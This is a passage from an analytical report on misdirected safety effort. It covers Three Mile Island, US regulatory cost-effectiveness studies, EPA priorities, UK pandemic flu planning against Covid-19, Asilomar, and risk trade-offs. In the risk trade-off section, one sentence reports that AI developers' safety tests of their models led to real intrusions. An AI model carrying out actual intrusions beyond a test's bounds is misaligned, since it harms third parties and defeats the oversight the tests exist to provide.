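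The Kemeny Commission was more definite about hydrogen. Very hot fuel cladding reacts with steam and gives off hydrogen, which can explode. During licensing, the utility maintained, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed, that after a large break, hydrogen would take weeks to build up significantly in the containment building, the strong structure around the reactor. The Kemeny Commission reports that the small leak produced enough within ten hours to cause a burn or explosion there. Some NRC officials later believed, wrongly, that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel was about to explode, and they discussed evacuating the area. This false alarm added to the severe stress that the Kemeny Commission judged to be the accident's main effect on health.

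The rules made it harder to notice what the analysis had left out. They had become so long and complex that the NRC, the utility and its suppliers spent immense effort complying with them, and the Commission complained that people equated compliance with safety. That assumption is dangerous when the rules are based on an incomplete list of hazards. A utility can meet every requirement about large breaks without learning anything about small ones, and an inspector who checks only for compliance will find nothing wrong.

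Attention to the large break explains only part of what went wrong. The Commission also criticised the operators' training, which left even senior operators without a deep enough understanding of the plant, and procedures so confusing that operators could read them as instructions to do the wrong thing. An NRC official told the Commission that people had thought of the operator as "a force for good", who could only improve matters, so leaving operators out of an analysis seemed cautious. People could have made that mistake whichever equipment failure they were considering.

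### Known but neglected

The small leak was not an unknown hazard. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and about twenty minutes after the valve had stuck open the operators shut a second valve that stopped the leak, so there was no serious damage. The Kemeny Commission found that at least three people then identified the danger:

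- An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that at full power the same event would quite possibly, "perhaps probably", have uncovered the core. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions.
- An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make mistakes in an accident of this kind.
- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure more than a year before the accident. The manufacturer and the NRC both received his analysis.

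None of this led anyone to send the utilities new instructions. The Commission called the general problem a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety questions and even studied them, but did not resolve them or tell those who needed to know.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had also covered small breaks. According to the Kemeny Commission, the study showed that leaks like the one at Three Mile Island were much more likely than the large breaks used for design, and could have the same consequences. American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years by the time of that accident (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and the study's figures implied that such an accident should have been expected in that period. If an accident like this happened on average once in 400 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time would be about 63 per cent. The NRC had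 not systematically used the study when it reviewed designs.

The industry therefore misranked small breaks. They were on the list of hazards, with an estimated likelihood, but regulators gave them too little attention. The operators' mistake was closer to having the wrong mechanism in mind. They knew that a reactor could lose its cooling water, but nobody had taught them that this could happen while the pressuriser was filling up.

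### When the worst case covers the rest

Engineers often design a plant to survive a bounding case, the worst accident they consider, and assume it will then survive anything less. This saves a lot of analysis and is often correct, but it is reliable only for lesser accidents that differ from the bounding case in size and not in mechanism. A bridge that can hold a 40-ton lorry can hold a car, but a crowd that weighs less than the lorry may still make the bridge sway dangerously by walking in step, because it loads the bridge in a different way.

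A safeguard that can handle the largest accident can also handle every smaller one, provided that smaller accidents never require more of it than larger ones. This condition has to hold separately for each safeguard, and at Three Mile Island it failed for the operators. They have little to do in a large break, because automatic equipment has to respond before they can, but in a small one they have to work out what is happening and keep the pumps running.

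| | Break of a large pipe | Stuck relief valve |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Needs an extremely fast response | Leaked for over two hours |
| Who must respond | Automatic equipment | Operators as well as equipment |
| Significant hydrogen in the containment building | Expected only after weeks | Present within ten hours |
| Likelihood | Lower | Much higher |

The assumption was roughly right about the equipment. The pumps could have coped with the stuck valve and prevented the accident, but the operators did not understand why they should leave the pumps on.

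Emergency planners made a similar mistake. The NRC required each utility to imagine a very serious accident and mark the zone where people would receive an extremely large dose of radiation. At Three Mile Island the zone extended only two miles. The real accident was far less serious than the imagined one, yet officials considered evacuating people as far as 20 miles away, and the Kemeny Commission found almost no detailed plans in the nearby communities. Planning for one extreme dose left officials without guidance on protecting people who might receive smaller ones. The Commission recommended that planners consider a variety of accidents, particularly smaller ones, because they are more likely.

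At Hixon, by contrast, a bounding case would have worked. A stalled lorry and a slow one differ mainly in how long they block the line, so a rule that protected trains from stalled vehicles would probably have protected them from slow ones too. The requirement to telephone the signalman was such a rule. But British Railways had dismissed stalling as too unlikely, and the hauliers never separately considered slow crossings, which were routine for the heaviest transporters. People who set aside the worst case because it is rare also need to check whether milder versions of it are common.

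### What the preparations achieved

Preparing for the large break still protected the public. The containment building, part of a design based on such accidents, helped hold back most of the radioactive material that escaped from the fuel. According to the Kemeny Commission, between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine reached the environment, while millions stayed inside the plant. Larger amounts of chemically inert radioactive gases escaped, mostly through the auxiliary building next door. One projection put the expected number of extra cancer deaths among the roughly two million people living within 50 miles at 0.7, which implies about a 50 per cent chance of none.

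The Commission also calculated that even if the core had melted through the reactor vessel, the containment building and the rock beneath it would probably have prevented a large release. It could not be certain, because it had not examined every weak point in the building or every further mistake operators might make. It still concluded that the accident had gone too far to be tolerable, because the people trying to control it no longer understood the state of the reactor. The accident did little physical harm to the public, but for several days nobody had good reason to be confident that it would not do more. The accident cost $1 billion to $2 billion, or more if the reactor never ran again.

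### Evidence from failures alone

Turner's evidence has a serious weakness. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who also studied disasters, pointed out in a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work, that accident investigators look only at systems that broke down and leave out similar ones that did not. Suppose that investigators find a decoy in nine out of ten disasters. We would also need to know how many organisations with no disaster were preoccupied with some hazard, which inquiries do not show. If that figure were also nine out of ten, we could not use decoys to identify which organisations are in danger.

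The inquiries into Hixon and Three Mile Island also describe a few cases that ended well. Six other abnormal loads belonging to English Electric had crossed at Hixon in the two months before the accident. Operators at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor of the same make as Three Mile Island's, misread the same signs, but the core was unharmed. American reactors ran for hundreds of reactor-years while regulators were preoccupied with large breaks, and the Kemeny Commission knew of no evidence that any member of the public had been hurt. Attention can stay on the wrong hazard for a long time without a disaster, because the harm also depends on chance, such as when the next train is due or how much power the reactor is producing.

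These cases do not show how much preoccupation with one hazard raises the risk from another. To find that out, researchers would need to compare accident numbers across many similar organisations, some preoccupied with one hazard and some not. But an inquiry can trace how attention to one hazard led people to neglect another in a particular case. At Three Mile Island the connection is fairly well documented, because people stated in advance that smaller breaks needed less analysis, and the wrong expectation about hydrogen came from a licensing process that concentrated on large breaks. The connection is weaker at Hixon, because Groves would have driven onto the crossing slowly even if there had been no wires.

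### Hindsight

Once a disaster has happened, the hazard that caused it looks obvious, and it is easy to blame people for missing it. A lawyer for the Ministry of Transport made this point at the start of the Hixon inquiry, and its chairman promised to keep it in mind. Turner warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight, and noticed that inquiries turn a vague problem into a well-defined one. Three days after the Hixon collision, Wynn's began to print an instruction on every route telling drivers to get permission from the signal box before using an automatic crossing. It is now hard to imagine how the firm failed to think of this instruction before the collision.

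Using only what people knew or had written before the accident can reduce the effect of hindsight. Both cases pass this test reasonably well. Wynn's had written down that trains arrived within seconds, and the directors knew how slowly their vehicles crossed. The warnings about the stuck valve came from people in three organisations, followed a real incident, and described the same mistake that operators later made.

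Hindsight can still mislead in the choice of documents. Investigators search the files for warnings about the accident that happened and have no reason to count warnings about accidents that did not. If engineers at Babcock & Wilcox sent hundreds of equally urgent memos each year, managers could hardly have known which one to act on. The Commission does not say how many such memos there were. But the engineer in this case was asking only for clear instructions to operators, which would have cost very little, so managers would have been right to act on warnings like this even if many of them came to nothing.

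## What misdirected safety spending has cost

Spending money on a minor danger can lead to deaths without causing any accident, because the same money might have protected more people from something else. Those people die of cancer or in car crashes, and nobody investigates the spending decision. To estimate this loss, researchers have to compare safety measures by their cost and how much life they save.

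### The estimate of 60,000 lives

Such comparisons used to be difficult because analysts measured benefits in different ways. Graham and Vaupel (1981) examined 35 studies of health, safety and environmental programmes and found considerable disagreement about how to value a life. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, avoided the problem by calculating what each measure costs per year of life saved. A measure that lets someone live to 80 instead of dying at 45, for example, saves 35 life-years. They covered 587 US measures, including vaccinations, fire prevention and limits on toxic chemicals. Some saved more money than they cost, while the most expensive came to $99 billion per life-year, according to Heinzerling's (2002) critique of this research, *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory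 Reform*.

Tammy Tengs and John Graham, then director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, went on to ask how many more lives the same money could save. Their answer, published in 1996, was 60,200 a year. Tengs explained the method in a 1997 report for the NCPA, an American policy institute:

- They kept the 185 measures that had national figures for yearly cost and effect.
- They asked experts what share of the people who could benefit from each measure already received it.
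- They multiplied each measure's full cost and effect by that share. Added up, the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 life-years.
- They then imagined spending the $21.4 billion afresh. They paid in full for the measure with the lowest cost per life-year, then the next lowest, and so on until the money ran out at a cost of about $600,000 per life-year.

Spending the money this way would save about 1,230,000 life-years, roughly twice as many. Alternatively, Americans could save the same number of lives as before for $31.1 billion less. The savings can exceed the full $21.4 billion only because some measures save more in medical bills than they cost.

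The cost of saving a year of life varies widely between safety measures. Screening every black newborn for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, and treating those affected would cost $226,876 a year and save 961 life-years, at $236 each. Hospitals already screened about 80 per cent, so screening the rest would cost about $45,000 and save another 192 life-years. Plants that refine phosphorus spent $2.8 million a year on controlling radioactive emissions, which saved at most one life a decade, at $5.4 million per life-year. Moving $45,000 from the plants to the hospitals would therefore gain 192 life-years and lose about three days of life.

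The example makes the exchange look easier than it is. A plant probably can't remove 1.6 per cent of its emission controls. Once hospitals are screening every baby, the other $2.75 million can't buy any more life-years at $236 each and has to be spent on something less efficient. The national estimate accounts for this limit by stopping funding for each measure at full coverage. But it assumes that the unit cost stays the same up to that point, and the last fifth of newborns may be harder to reach than the first four-fifths.

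Attending to the wrong hazards explains only part of the loss. Doctors already knew that smoking during pregnancy was dangerous, and advising women to stop saves more money than it costs, but experts estimated that only 80 per cent of pregnant smokers received the advice. The figure of 60,200 includes lives lost because people underused a cheap remedy for a hazard they had ranked correctly.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's rankings

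The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared hazards more directly with the attention they received. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 of its senior managers and staff compared 31 environmental problems for a report called *Unfinished Business*. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990), a later review by 39 scientists and other experts, reports that the EPA group considered four kinds of risk separately: cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and effects on welfare, such as poor visibility. The group judged only the risk that remained after the controls the law already required.

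Their judgements differed sharply from public concern, which a newsletter on EJnet reported from the opinion polls that the EPA cited.

| Problem | Remaining risk, according to EPA staff | Public concern |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | Relatively high | Low |
| Global warming | Relatively high | Low |
| Pesticides | Relatively high | Medium |
| Hazardous waste sites | Relatively low | High |

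Spending tended to follow the right-hand column. According to *Comparative Risk*, an encyclopedia article, the agency's staff concluded that its priorities matched public opinion more closely than their own estimates of risk. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that problems such as waste sites received a lot of federal money, while indoor air pollution and pesticides received far less.

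Public concern affected the EPA's spending through legislation. People noticed smog or dead fish and complained to Congress, which passed a law about that problem and gave the EPA money to enforce it. Each office then administered its own law and rarely asked how serious its problem was compared with the others. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, also lists bureaucratic habits and poor data among the obstacles to setting priorities objectively.

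A mismatch between spending and remaining risk does not prove that the money was wasted. *Unfinished Business* pointed out that some problems may have been low-risk because the EPA was working on them. A town that rarely floods because it spends heavily on its flood wall would be wrong to stop maintaining it. To decide whether to move money, the EPA needed to know how much risk the next dollar would remove from each problem. The Science Advisory Board therefore recommended that the agency look for the best opportunities to reduce risk, as well as the largest risks.

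The Board also doubted the rankings. Its health subcommittee questioned whether anyone could yet rank health risks accurately, because there was so little data on people's exposure to each pollutant and its long-term toxicity. The list of 31 problems followed the agency's laws and departments, so staff had to compare pollutants with sources of pollution and with groups of people. The list also left out the loss of habitats and of genetic diversity, which the Board considered very serious. Still, the Board welcomed the exercise because the EPA had at last compared its problems with one another.

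Neither review estimated how many more lives the EPA could have saved with different priorities. Tengs's figures suggest that the number was a small part of the national total. According to Heinzerling, reallocating money within the EPA would have produced less than 2 per cent of the gain that Tengs and Graham found. The only large opportunity they identified in controlling toxic substances was removing radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. This fits the EPA staff's view that indoor air pollution deserved more attention. Heinzerling objects that the agency would then turn from restraining polluters to encouraging people to caulk their basements, but that would be a poor reason not to remove radon.

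### Counting money that nobody spent

Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder" and told Congress that the research showed a need to reform federal regulation. In 2001 he took charge of the White House office that reviews new regulations. Heinzerling, a law professor who had opposed his appointment, argued that the research did not support his case for reform.

Her most damaging point is that many of the measures had not been adopted. Of the 185, 90 were environmental controls of the kind the EPA would issue, and the agency had put only 11 of them into effect. Nobody had proposed the $99 billion measure, which would have controlled chloroform from paper mills. If Tengs and Graham counted such controls as current spending, their reallocation included money that nobody was spending.

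In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002), Tengs defended the research. She had earlier told the Senate that she and Graham assumed no use for only 20 of the 185 measures, and that experts thought companies might have adopted some controls without a rule. So she and Graham counted at least 59 of the 79 controls that never took effect as partly in use. Heinzerling finds it implausible that companies would voluntarily adopt controls costing millions of dollars per life saved. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), she adds that Tengs and Graham still had not revealed which controls they had counted, or to what extent. In one case where the assumption is known, they were clearly wrong, because they treated a ban on asbestos products as fully in force although a court had overturned it in 1991.

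This objection weakens the case against regulation much more than it weakens the national estimate. Tengs's NCPA report attributes $4.11 billion of the $21.4 billion to 139 government regulations, so imaginary spending on rules was probably at most about a fifth of the total. At the cut-off price of $600,000 per life-year, $4.11 billion buys only about 7,000 life-years. Even if the real loss were several times that, most of the gain of over 600,000 life-years would remain. But Tengs also claimed that spending the same $4.11 billion on better regulations would save 211,000 life-years instead of 94,000. That claim depends on how much of the spending on rules was real, and nobody can check it without the missing data.

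More than half of the gain was in medicine and only about 5 per cent was in controlling toxic substances, which is a further problem for Graham's argument. Tengs herself told the Senate that the papers were not focused on the EPA. Graham later argued in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, drawing on his White House experience, that comparing costs and benefits can also help protect or advance valuable safety rules. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't answer Heinzerling's criticism of how he used these results.

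Heinzerling also found measures listed more than once because different analysts had studied them. A ban on one type of foam insulation was listed at $11,000 and again at $220,000 per life-year, and arsenic controls at glass plants were listed at $2.3 million and again at $51 million. The radioactive emission controls at phosphorus plants appeared five times. If Tengs and Graham moved money between estimates for the same measure, part of the gain they calculated came only from disagreement between analysts. They did not publish enough detail to show whether this happened.

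### Whether freed money reaches a better use

Even if every figure were correct, cutting an inefficient safeguard would not automatically pay for an efficient one. If the EPA had dropped its rule on phosphorus plants, their owners would have kept the $2.8 million, and no law would have made them spend it on screening babies. Tengs added private and public spending together to measure the cost to society as a whole, which is a sensible way to find waste but not to predict where the money would go afterwards.

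Repealing a very expensive rule could save some lives even if none of the money saved went to a public programme. The usual reasoning is that regulation lowers people's incomes, so they spend less on their own health and safety. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, calculate the cost per life saved above which a regulation is likely to cause more deaths than it prevents. Extra household income would still save far fewer lives per dollar than sickle cell screening.

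The EPA found it difficult to move money even within its own budget. The Science Advisory Board urged the agency in 1990 to use whatever discretion it had to direct its budget to the most serious risks. GAO recommended that the EPA work with Congress to shift resources from smaller risks to greater ones, and later recorded the recommendation as closed and not implemented. The EPA said it was doing this as far as the law allowed. GAO agreed that the agency had been responsive, but thought that nobody could ever fully carry out such a recommendation. Laws that assign money to particular hazards can keep it there after people recognise that other hazards are worse.

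Heinzerling also asks why the money for better safeguards should come from other safeguards. Tengs and Graham did not consider cutting farm subsidies, military spending or support for tobacco, and Tengs replied that it made scientific sense to limit the study to measures that save lives. Including other kinds of spending would strengthen their conclusion that the country could save more lives with the money it has, but it would weaken the case for taking that money from environmental protection.

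### What a count of life-years leaves out

Counting life-years leaves out nonfatal illnesses and damage to ecosystems. Tengs pointed out that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too. Seat belts, for example, also prevent injuries. Heinzerling accepts this, but thinks the count leaves out more of the benefits of environmental measures because they almost always protect ecosystems as well as people. She is probably right, and this makes the ranking of environmental measures less reliable.

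Tengs and Graham also discounted future benefits by 5 per cent a year, so a year of life 42 years away counts as about one-eighth of a year now. This reduces the apparent value of preventing diseases such as cancer that often develop decades after exposure. Tengs defended discounting with the familiar argument that if future lives counted fully, it would always seem better to invest the money and save more lives later, so nobody would ever spend it. Heinzerling replies that nobody behaves like this, and that many environmental measures must be taken now to work at all. Different discounting would change many of the rankings, but even with no discounting, the controls at phosphorus plants cost at least $28 million per life.

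Another objection is that counting life-years ignores who bears a risk and whether they agreed to it. A company that releases radioactive dust over its neighbours seems to owe them protection in a way that it does not owe strangers treatment for an inherited disease. Someone could therefore accept every number in the study and still reject the exchange. Heinzerling raises a related objection about equality, that counting life-years favours measures that protect the young and healthy over those that protect the old and sick.

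These moral objections weaken the case for moving the money, but they do not change the estimate of lost life. Nor do they all support keeping the existing safeguard. Babies with sickle cell disease did not consent to their risk either, and anyone who insists on the phosphorus controls has to explain why the company's duty to its neighbours matters more than 192 life-years. One answer is to make the company pay for its controls and find the $45,000 elsewhere.

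### When costs and effects are unknown

Safety spending can be badly out of line with need for years without anyone correcting it. Tengs found no relation between how cost-effective a measure was and how widely Americans used it, even though many of the measures were familiar and researchers had published figures for them. People responsible for a new technology have less information, so they can't assume their spending will match need any better.

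The estimate of 60,200 lives and the claim that better spending would double the benefit don't apply to a new technology. Both require figures for what each safeguard costs, how much harm it prevents and how widely people already use it. Only 185 of the original 587 measures had the national figures, and most safeguards for a new technology have none. When two estimates for one measure differ twentyfold, as they did for arsenic, analysts can't reliably rank safeguards that differ fivefold. They could still rank sickle cell screening above the phosphorus controls, which cost about 23,000 times as much per life-year.

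Rough priorities may sometimes be good enough. In her NCPA report, Tengs compared several ways of spending the $210 million a year that went to ten measures. Actual spending saved 7,645 life-years, and spending by cost-effectiveness would have saved 9,325. Starting with the measures that affected the most people would have saved 8,999, about four-fifths of the possible improvement. However, under every rule she tried, the money fully covered advice to pregnant smokers, which saved more life-years than any other measure it could fully fund. Researchers had also already estimated the effects of the measures on her list, and a crude rule might do much worse when some safeguards do not work.

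Ranking safety measures by known cost-effectiveness also puts hazards with poor data at a disadvantage. Tengs and colleagues could include only measures whose costs and benefits someone had calculated, so their list would have omitted a valuable safeguard against a poorly understood danger. The Science Advisory Board took a different approach to climate change and ozone loss, arguing that when harm could be very widespread and recovery very slow, people should treat early action like an insurance premium, even if the data are incomplete. This argument requires some evidence that the harm is possible, because otherwise it would justify acting against any imagined catastrophe. For ozone loss, Molina and Rowland had supplied a plausible mechanism in 1974.

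## Whether protection against one hazard helps or hurts against another

People who can't tell which hazard is worst may still be fairly safe if their safeguards work against several. A smoke alarm bought for fear of faulty wiring also warns of a pan burning on the stove. But window bars fitted to keep out burglars can trap a family in a fire. Transfer is the effect, good or bad, that a safeguard against one hazard has on another. Good transfer reduces the harm of attending to the wrong hazard, while bad transfer can leave people worse off than if they had done nothing.

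### Transfer in the worked example

In the earlier example, hazard A would cause 100 units of harm a year and hazard B 20, and each of four units of effort halved the remaining harm from one hazard without affecting the other. People who put all their effort into B left about 79 more units of harm a year than the best split would have.

Suppose instead that each unit of protection against one hazard also counts as half a unit against the other. People who put all four units into B now also get the equivalent of two units against A, which leaves 25 + 1.25 = 26.25 units of harm. Putting all four into A would have been best, leaving 6.25 + 5 = 11.25. The same mistake now adds 15 units of harm instead of 79.

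| Share of each unit that also counts against the other hazard | Harm left if all effort goes to B | Harm left by the best split | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101.25 | 22.4 | 78.9 |
| A quarter | 51.25 | 15.8 | 35.4 |
| Half | 26.25 | 11.25 | 15 |
| All | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

Even if protection against another hazard protects only weakly against hazard A, this first bit of protection prevents a great deal of harm, because A is large and nobody has done anything about it.

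Now suppose that each unit spent on B raises the harm from A by a tenth. The first unit cuts the harm from B by 10 and adds 10 to the harm from A, so the total doesn't change. The second removes 5 and adds 11. After four units, B, which was a real hazard, is almost eliminated, with its harm down to 1.25. But the harm from A has grown to about 146, so the total is about 148, compared with 120 if people had done nothing.

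### Influenza planning in the UK

British planners spent years preparing for pandemic influenza and then faced Covid-19, so their experience is a good test of whether preparing for one hazard helps against another. From 2005 until the eve of Covid-19, government assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. Hallett quotes the briefing that officials gave Matt Hancock when he became health secretary in July 2018. The officials estimated a 3 per cent chance of a flu pandemic each year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and 750,000 deaths in their "reasonable worst case". If every pandemic were that bad, flu pandemics would kill an average of 22,500 people a year.

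Planners had a separate scenario for other new infections, based on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease.

| Year of assessment | Deaths assumed in a flu pandemic | Deaths assumed from another new infection |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The two columns are not really comparable. The flu figures left out the effect of any countermeasures, while the 2019 figure for other infections assumed that basic contact tracing (finding the people a patient may have infected) would bring the outbreak under control. The low number therefore depended on contact tracing, and anyone who took it as a measure of the hazard would have seen little reason to expand contact tracing. The government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had also cautioned that nobody could yet estimate how likely or damaging such an infection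 would be, beyond saying that an event like SARS would probably happen.

New infections were on the list, so the mistake was mostly in how they were ranked, with the estimated damage far too low. Planners also used influenza as a bounding case, assuming that it represented all pandemics well enough. As with the large pipe break at Three Mile Island, that assumption holds only if other cases require the same response.

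### What carried over to Covid-19

Some of the preparations for flu did transfer to Covid-19. In 2016 the government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a flu pandemic, and afterwards officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill. According to the National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), the bill became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. In a government paper from the start of the outbreak, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials judged that Covid-19 was medically distinct from flu but that the legal powers needed for a widespread outbreak were "not fundamentally distinct", which made the draft useful.

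Hospitals also used the stockpile of masks, gloves and other protective equipment. The health department's most senior official told Hallett's inquiry that the country never ran out nationally, although some places had shortages. There was also a stockpile of antiviral drugs, but the National Audit Office points out that antivirals can treat influenza and not a coronavirus like the one that causes Covid-19. An antiviral acts on the biology of a particular kind of virus, while a mask works in much the same way against any respiratory virus.

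Some preparations that had nothing to do with disease helped. Officials told the National Audit Office that planning to leave the European Union without a deal had improved some departments' ability to handle a crisis. But the same planning took up 56 of the 94 full-time posts in the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the unit that coordinated emergency planning, and the government paused work on other emergencies. It is hard to say whether the planning helped more than it hurt.

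The UK government had no detailed plans for shielding vulnerable people, supporting jobs or managing the disruption to schools. It also had no system it could expand quickly for testing, tracing and isolating people. The UK did trace contacts and isolate patients for rare, deadly infections such as Ebola, but only on a small scale. Its four new treatment centres for rare, deadly airborne diseases had eight beds in total.

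Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, simulated an outbreak in England of MERS, another coronavirus disease, with 50 confirmed patients and about 650 possible contacts. At 13 contacts per patient, an outbreak with 1,000 new cases a day would require staff to follow up 13,000 more people every day. The UK's suitable preparations were far too small, and its larger ones did little to stop a virus spreading. Hallett found no adequate explanation for why planners had kept the two separate.

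### How much the choice of disease mattered

Hancock told the inquiry that preparing for flu instead of a coronavirus was a smaller error than the "flawed doctrine" of dealing with the effects of a pandemic instead of preventing them. As health secretary he had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic, so he had an interest in blaming its original design. But the strategy, which dated from 2011, largely supports his argument. It assumed that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, and it aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks. It also assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5 per cent of those people would die, which is 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. The plan could have left the country badly exposed even to the flu pandemic it was written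 for.

*UK pandemic preparedness*, a government outline of the flu plan, says that once containment had failed, officials would consider measures to slow the spread, such as social distancing. Hallett criticises them for not working out in advance which measures would be justified for which kind of disease, and for never rehearsing mass testing or a lockdown.

The preparations were also weak against flu itself. Exercise Cygnus concluded that the UK could not cope with a severe flu pandemic, and a government review in February and March 2020 rated 82 per cent of pandemic plans as unable to meet the demands of any actual incident. If planners had ranked coronaviruses higher but worked in the same way, they might have produced another inadequate plan.

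Defenders of the planning made several replies. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, said nobody could reasonably plan for everything, so the system relied on building capabilities and adapting them quickly. She thought her unit lacked the staff to work through many pandemic scenarios. Other witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", meaning a catastrophe that nobody could have foreseen. The Cabinet Office told the National Audit Office that scientists had considered a disease like Covid-19 less likely than a flu pandemic, and many other countries had also planned for flu. George Osborne, a former finance minister, said that as far as he knew no Western treasury had planned for a population staying at home for months. He argued that healthy public finances were the preparation that mattered. A government spokesperson claimed that preparing for flu had stopped the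 health service from being overwhelmed. The Canary, a left-wing news site, reported this claim and disputed it.

Hallett accepts that flu was and remains the greatest pandemic risk. She rejects the "black swan" description because SARS and MERS had already shown that a coronavirus could cause a serious outbreak. Hammond makes a good point about adapting capabilities, but planners need to have the right capabilities to adapt. Planners who consider only a scenario in which nobody can contain the virus have no reason to build a large system for containing one. Considering a few more scenarios would probably have exposed the gap, even if none had described Covid-19 accurately.

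### South Korea after MERS

South Korea had a large outbreak of MERS in 2015 and quarantined about 17,000 people. According to Hallett, the country responded by building up spare hospital beds, isolation rooms with ventilators and dialysis, and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. When Covid-19 arrived in January 2020, South Korea could detect cases and isolate people who might be contagious. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, also expanded its testing rapidly and made quarantine mandatory for people who might have been exposed.

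South Korea's planners had not predicted Covid-19 either. They had prepared for the return of MERS, which kills a much larger share of the people it infects, but their preparations were also effective against Covid-19, which spreads more easily. Laboratories that can process many samples are useful against any virus once scientists have developed a test for it. In the UK, the actions proposed after Exercise Alice included a briefing paper on South Korea's MERS outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, but the health department never completed either.

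This comparison is encouraging, but it makes South Korea's preparation look somewhat better than it was. MERS and Covid-19 are both caused by coronaviruses, so the protection did not have to transfer very far. Influenza usually passes more quickly from one person to the next, which leaves less time for tracing contacts, so the same system might have performed worse in the pandemic that British planners expected. The two countries also differed in their laws, their borders and the public's recent experience of an outbreak, so the choice of disease they had prepared for does not explain the whole difference in how they fared.

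### Containment at Asilomar

Safeguards can also outlast a hazard that turns out to be negligible. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. The American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put off the experiment. In 1974 he and other scientists called for a pause in some kinds of recombinant DNA experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how they could resume.

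The participants agreed to match containment to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and host bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the lab. They advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding.

The feared epidemic never came, either because the rules prevented it or because there was nothing to prevent. But the authorities relaxed the rules from the late 1970s onwards, and laboratories then did far more of this work on a far larger scale. If the rules had been holding back a serious danger, some sign of it should have appeared. Researchers also tested the danger directly. They put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found the DNA far less infectious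 in this form than the virus itself. Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since Asilomar had endangered public health. The original fear now looks largely like a false alarm, although scientists had little of this evidence in 1975.

The rules took time and money to follow. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, had signed the call for a pause but soon came to think the restrictions were a waste. Some of the precautions did protect against other hazards, though. A sealed cabinet holds in any microbe that could escape through the air, including the ordinary ones that infect laboratory workers. The weakened bacteria offered protection whatever gene a scientist put into them, but they didn't protect a scientist working with a dangerous microbe itself. The participants at Asilomar also set aside the question of biological weapons,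 and containment offers little protection against someone who releases a microbe on purpose.

The rules also helped if "unsafe" means lacking good evidence of safety. In 1974 nobody had good grounds for saying that the experiments were harmless. Containment let scientists gather evidence while limiting the risk to the public, and the rules could then be loosened as evidence accumulated. This seems worth a few years of inconvenience, though the rules would have been hard to justify if they had stayed in place after the evidence came in.

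The worked example gives a rough estimate of how much transfer reduces the harm caused by a false alarm. Without transfer, people who spent two units on A and two on an imaginary hazard left 45 units of harm, about 23 more than the best split would have left. If half of every unit also counts against each of the other hazards, they leave 17.5, about 6 more than the best split would then leave.

### Risk trade-offs

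In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham, who also worked on the estimate of 60,200 lives, and the lawyer Jonathan Wiener examined safeguards that create or increase other risks. They call the risk a safeguard is meant to reduce the "target risk" and the risk it creates or increases the "countervailing risk". They classify trade-offs by whether the two risks involve the same type of harm and affect the same people.

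| Their term | Type of harm | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same people | A locked cockpit door stops a hijacker but lets a pilot crash the plane |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same people | Aspirin prevents a heart attack but causes stomach bleeding |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different people | An airbag saves adults but kills a small child in the front seat |
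| Risk transformation | Different | Different people | CFCs spared households from toxic leaks but damaged the ozone layer |

Graham and Wiener use "risk transfer" more narrowly than this report uses "transfer", to mean only harm that moves to other people. They argue that decision-makers often overlook countervailing risks because an agency has a narrow remit or because the people who will bear the new risk have no say. AI developers have met the same problem when safety tests of their models led to real intrusions.

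In 2002 the legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz objected that analysts of risk trade-offs look hard for harmful side effects and neglect helpful ones. Britain's flu planning supports their objection, because an analyst who counted only its harmful side effects would miss the emergency law and the protective equipment. Someone who looks for just one kind of side effect will be biased either against safeguards or in favour of them.

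### The cockpit door of Germanwings flight 9525

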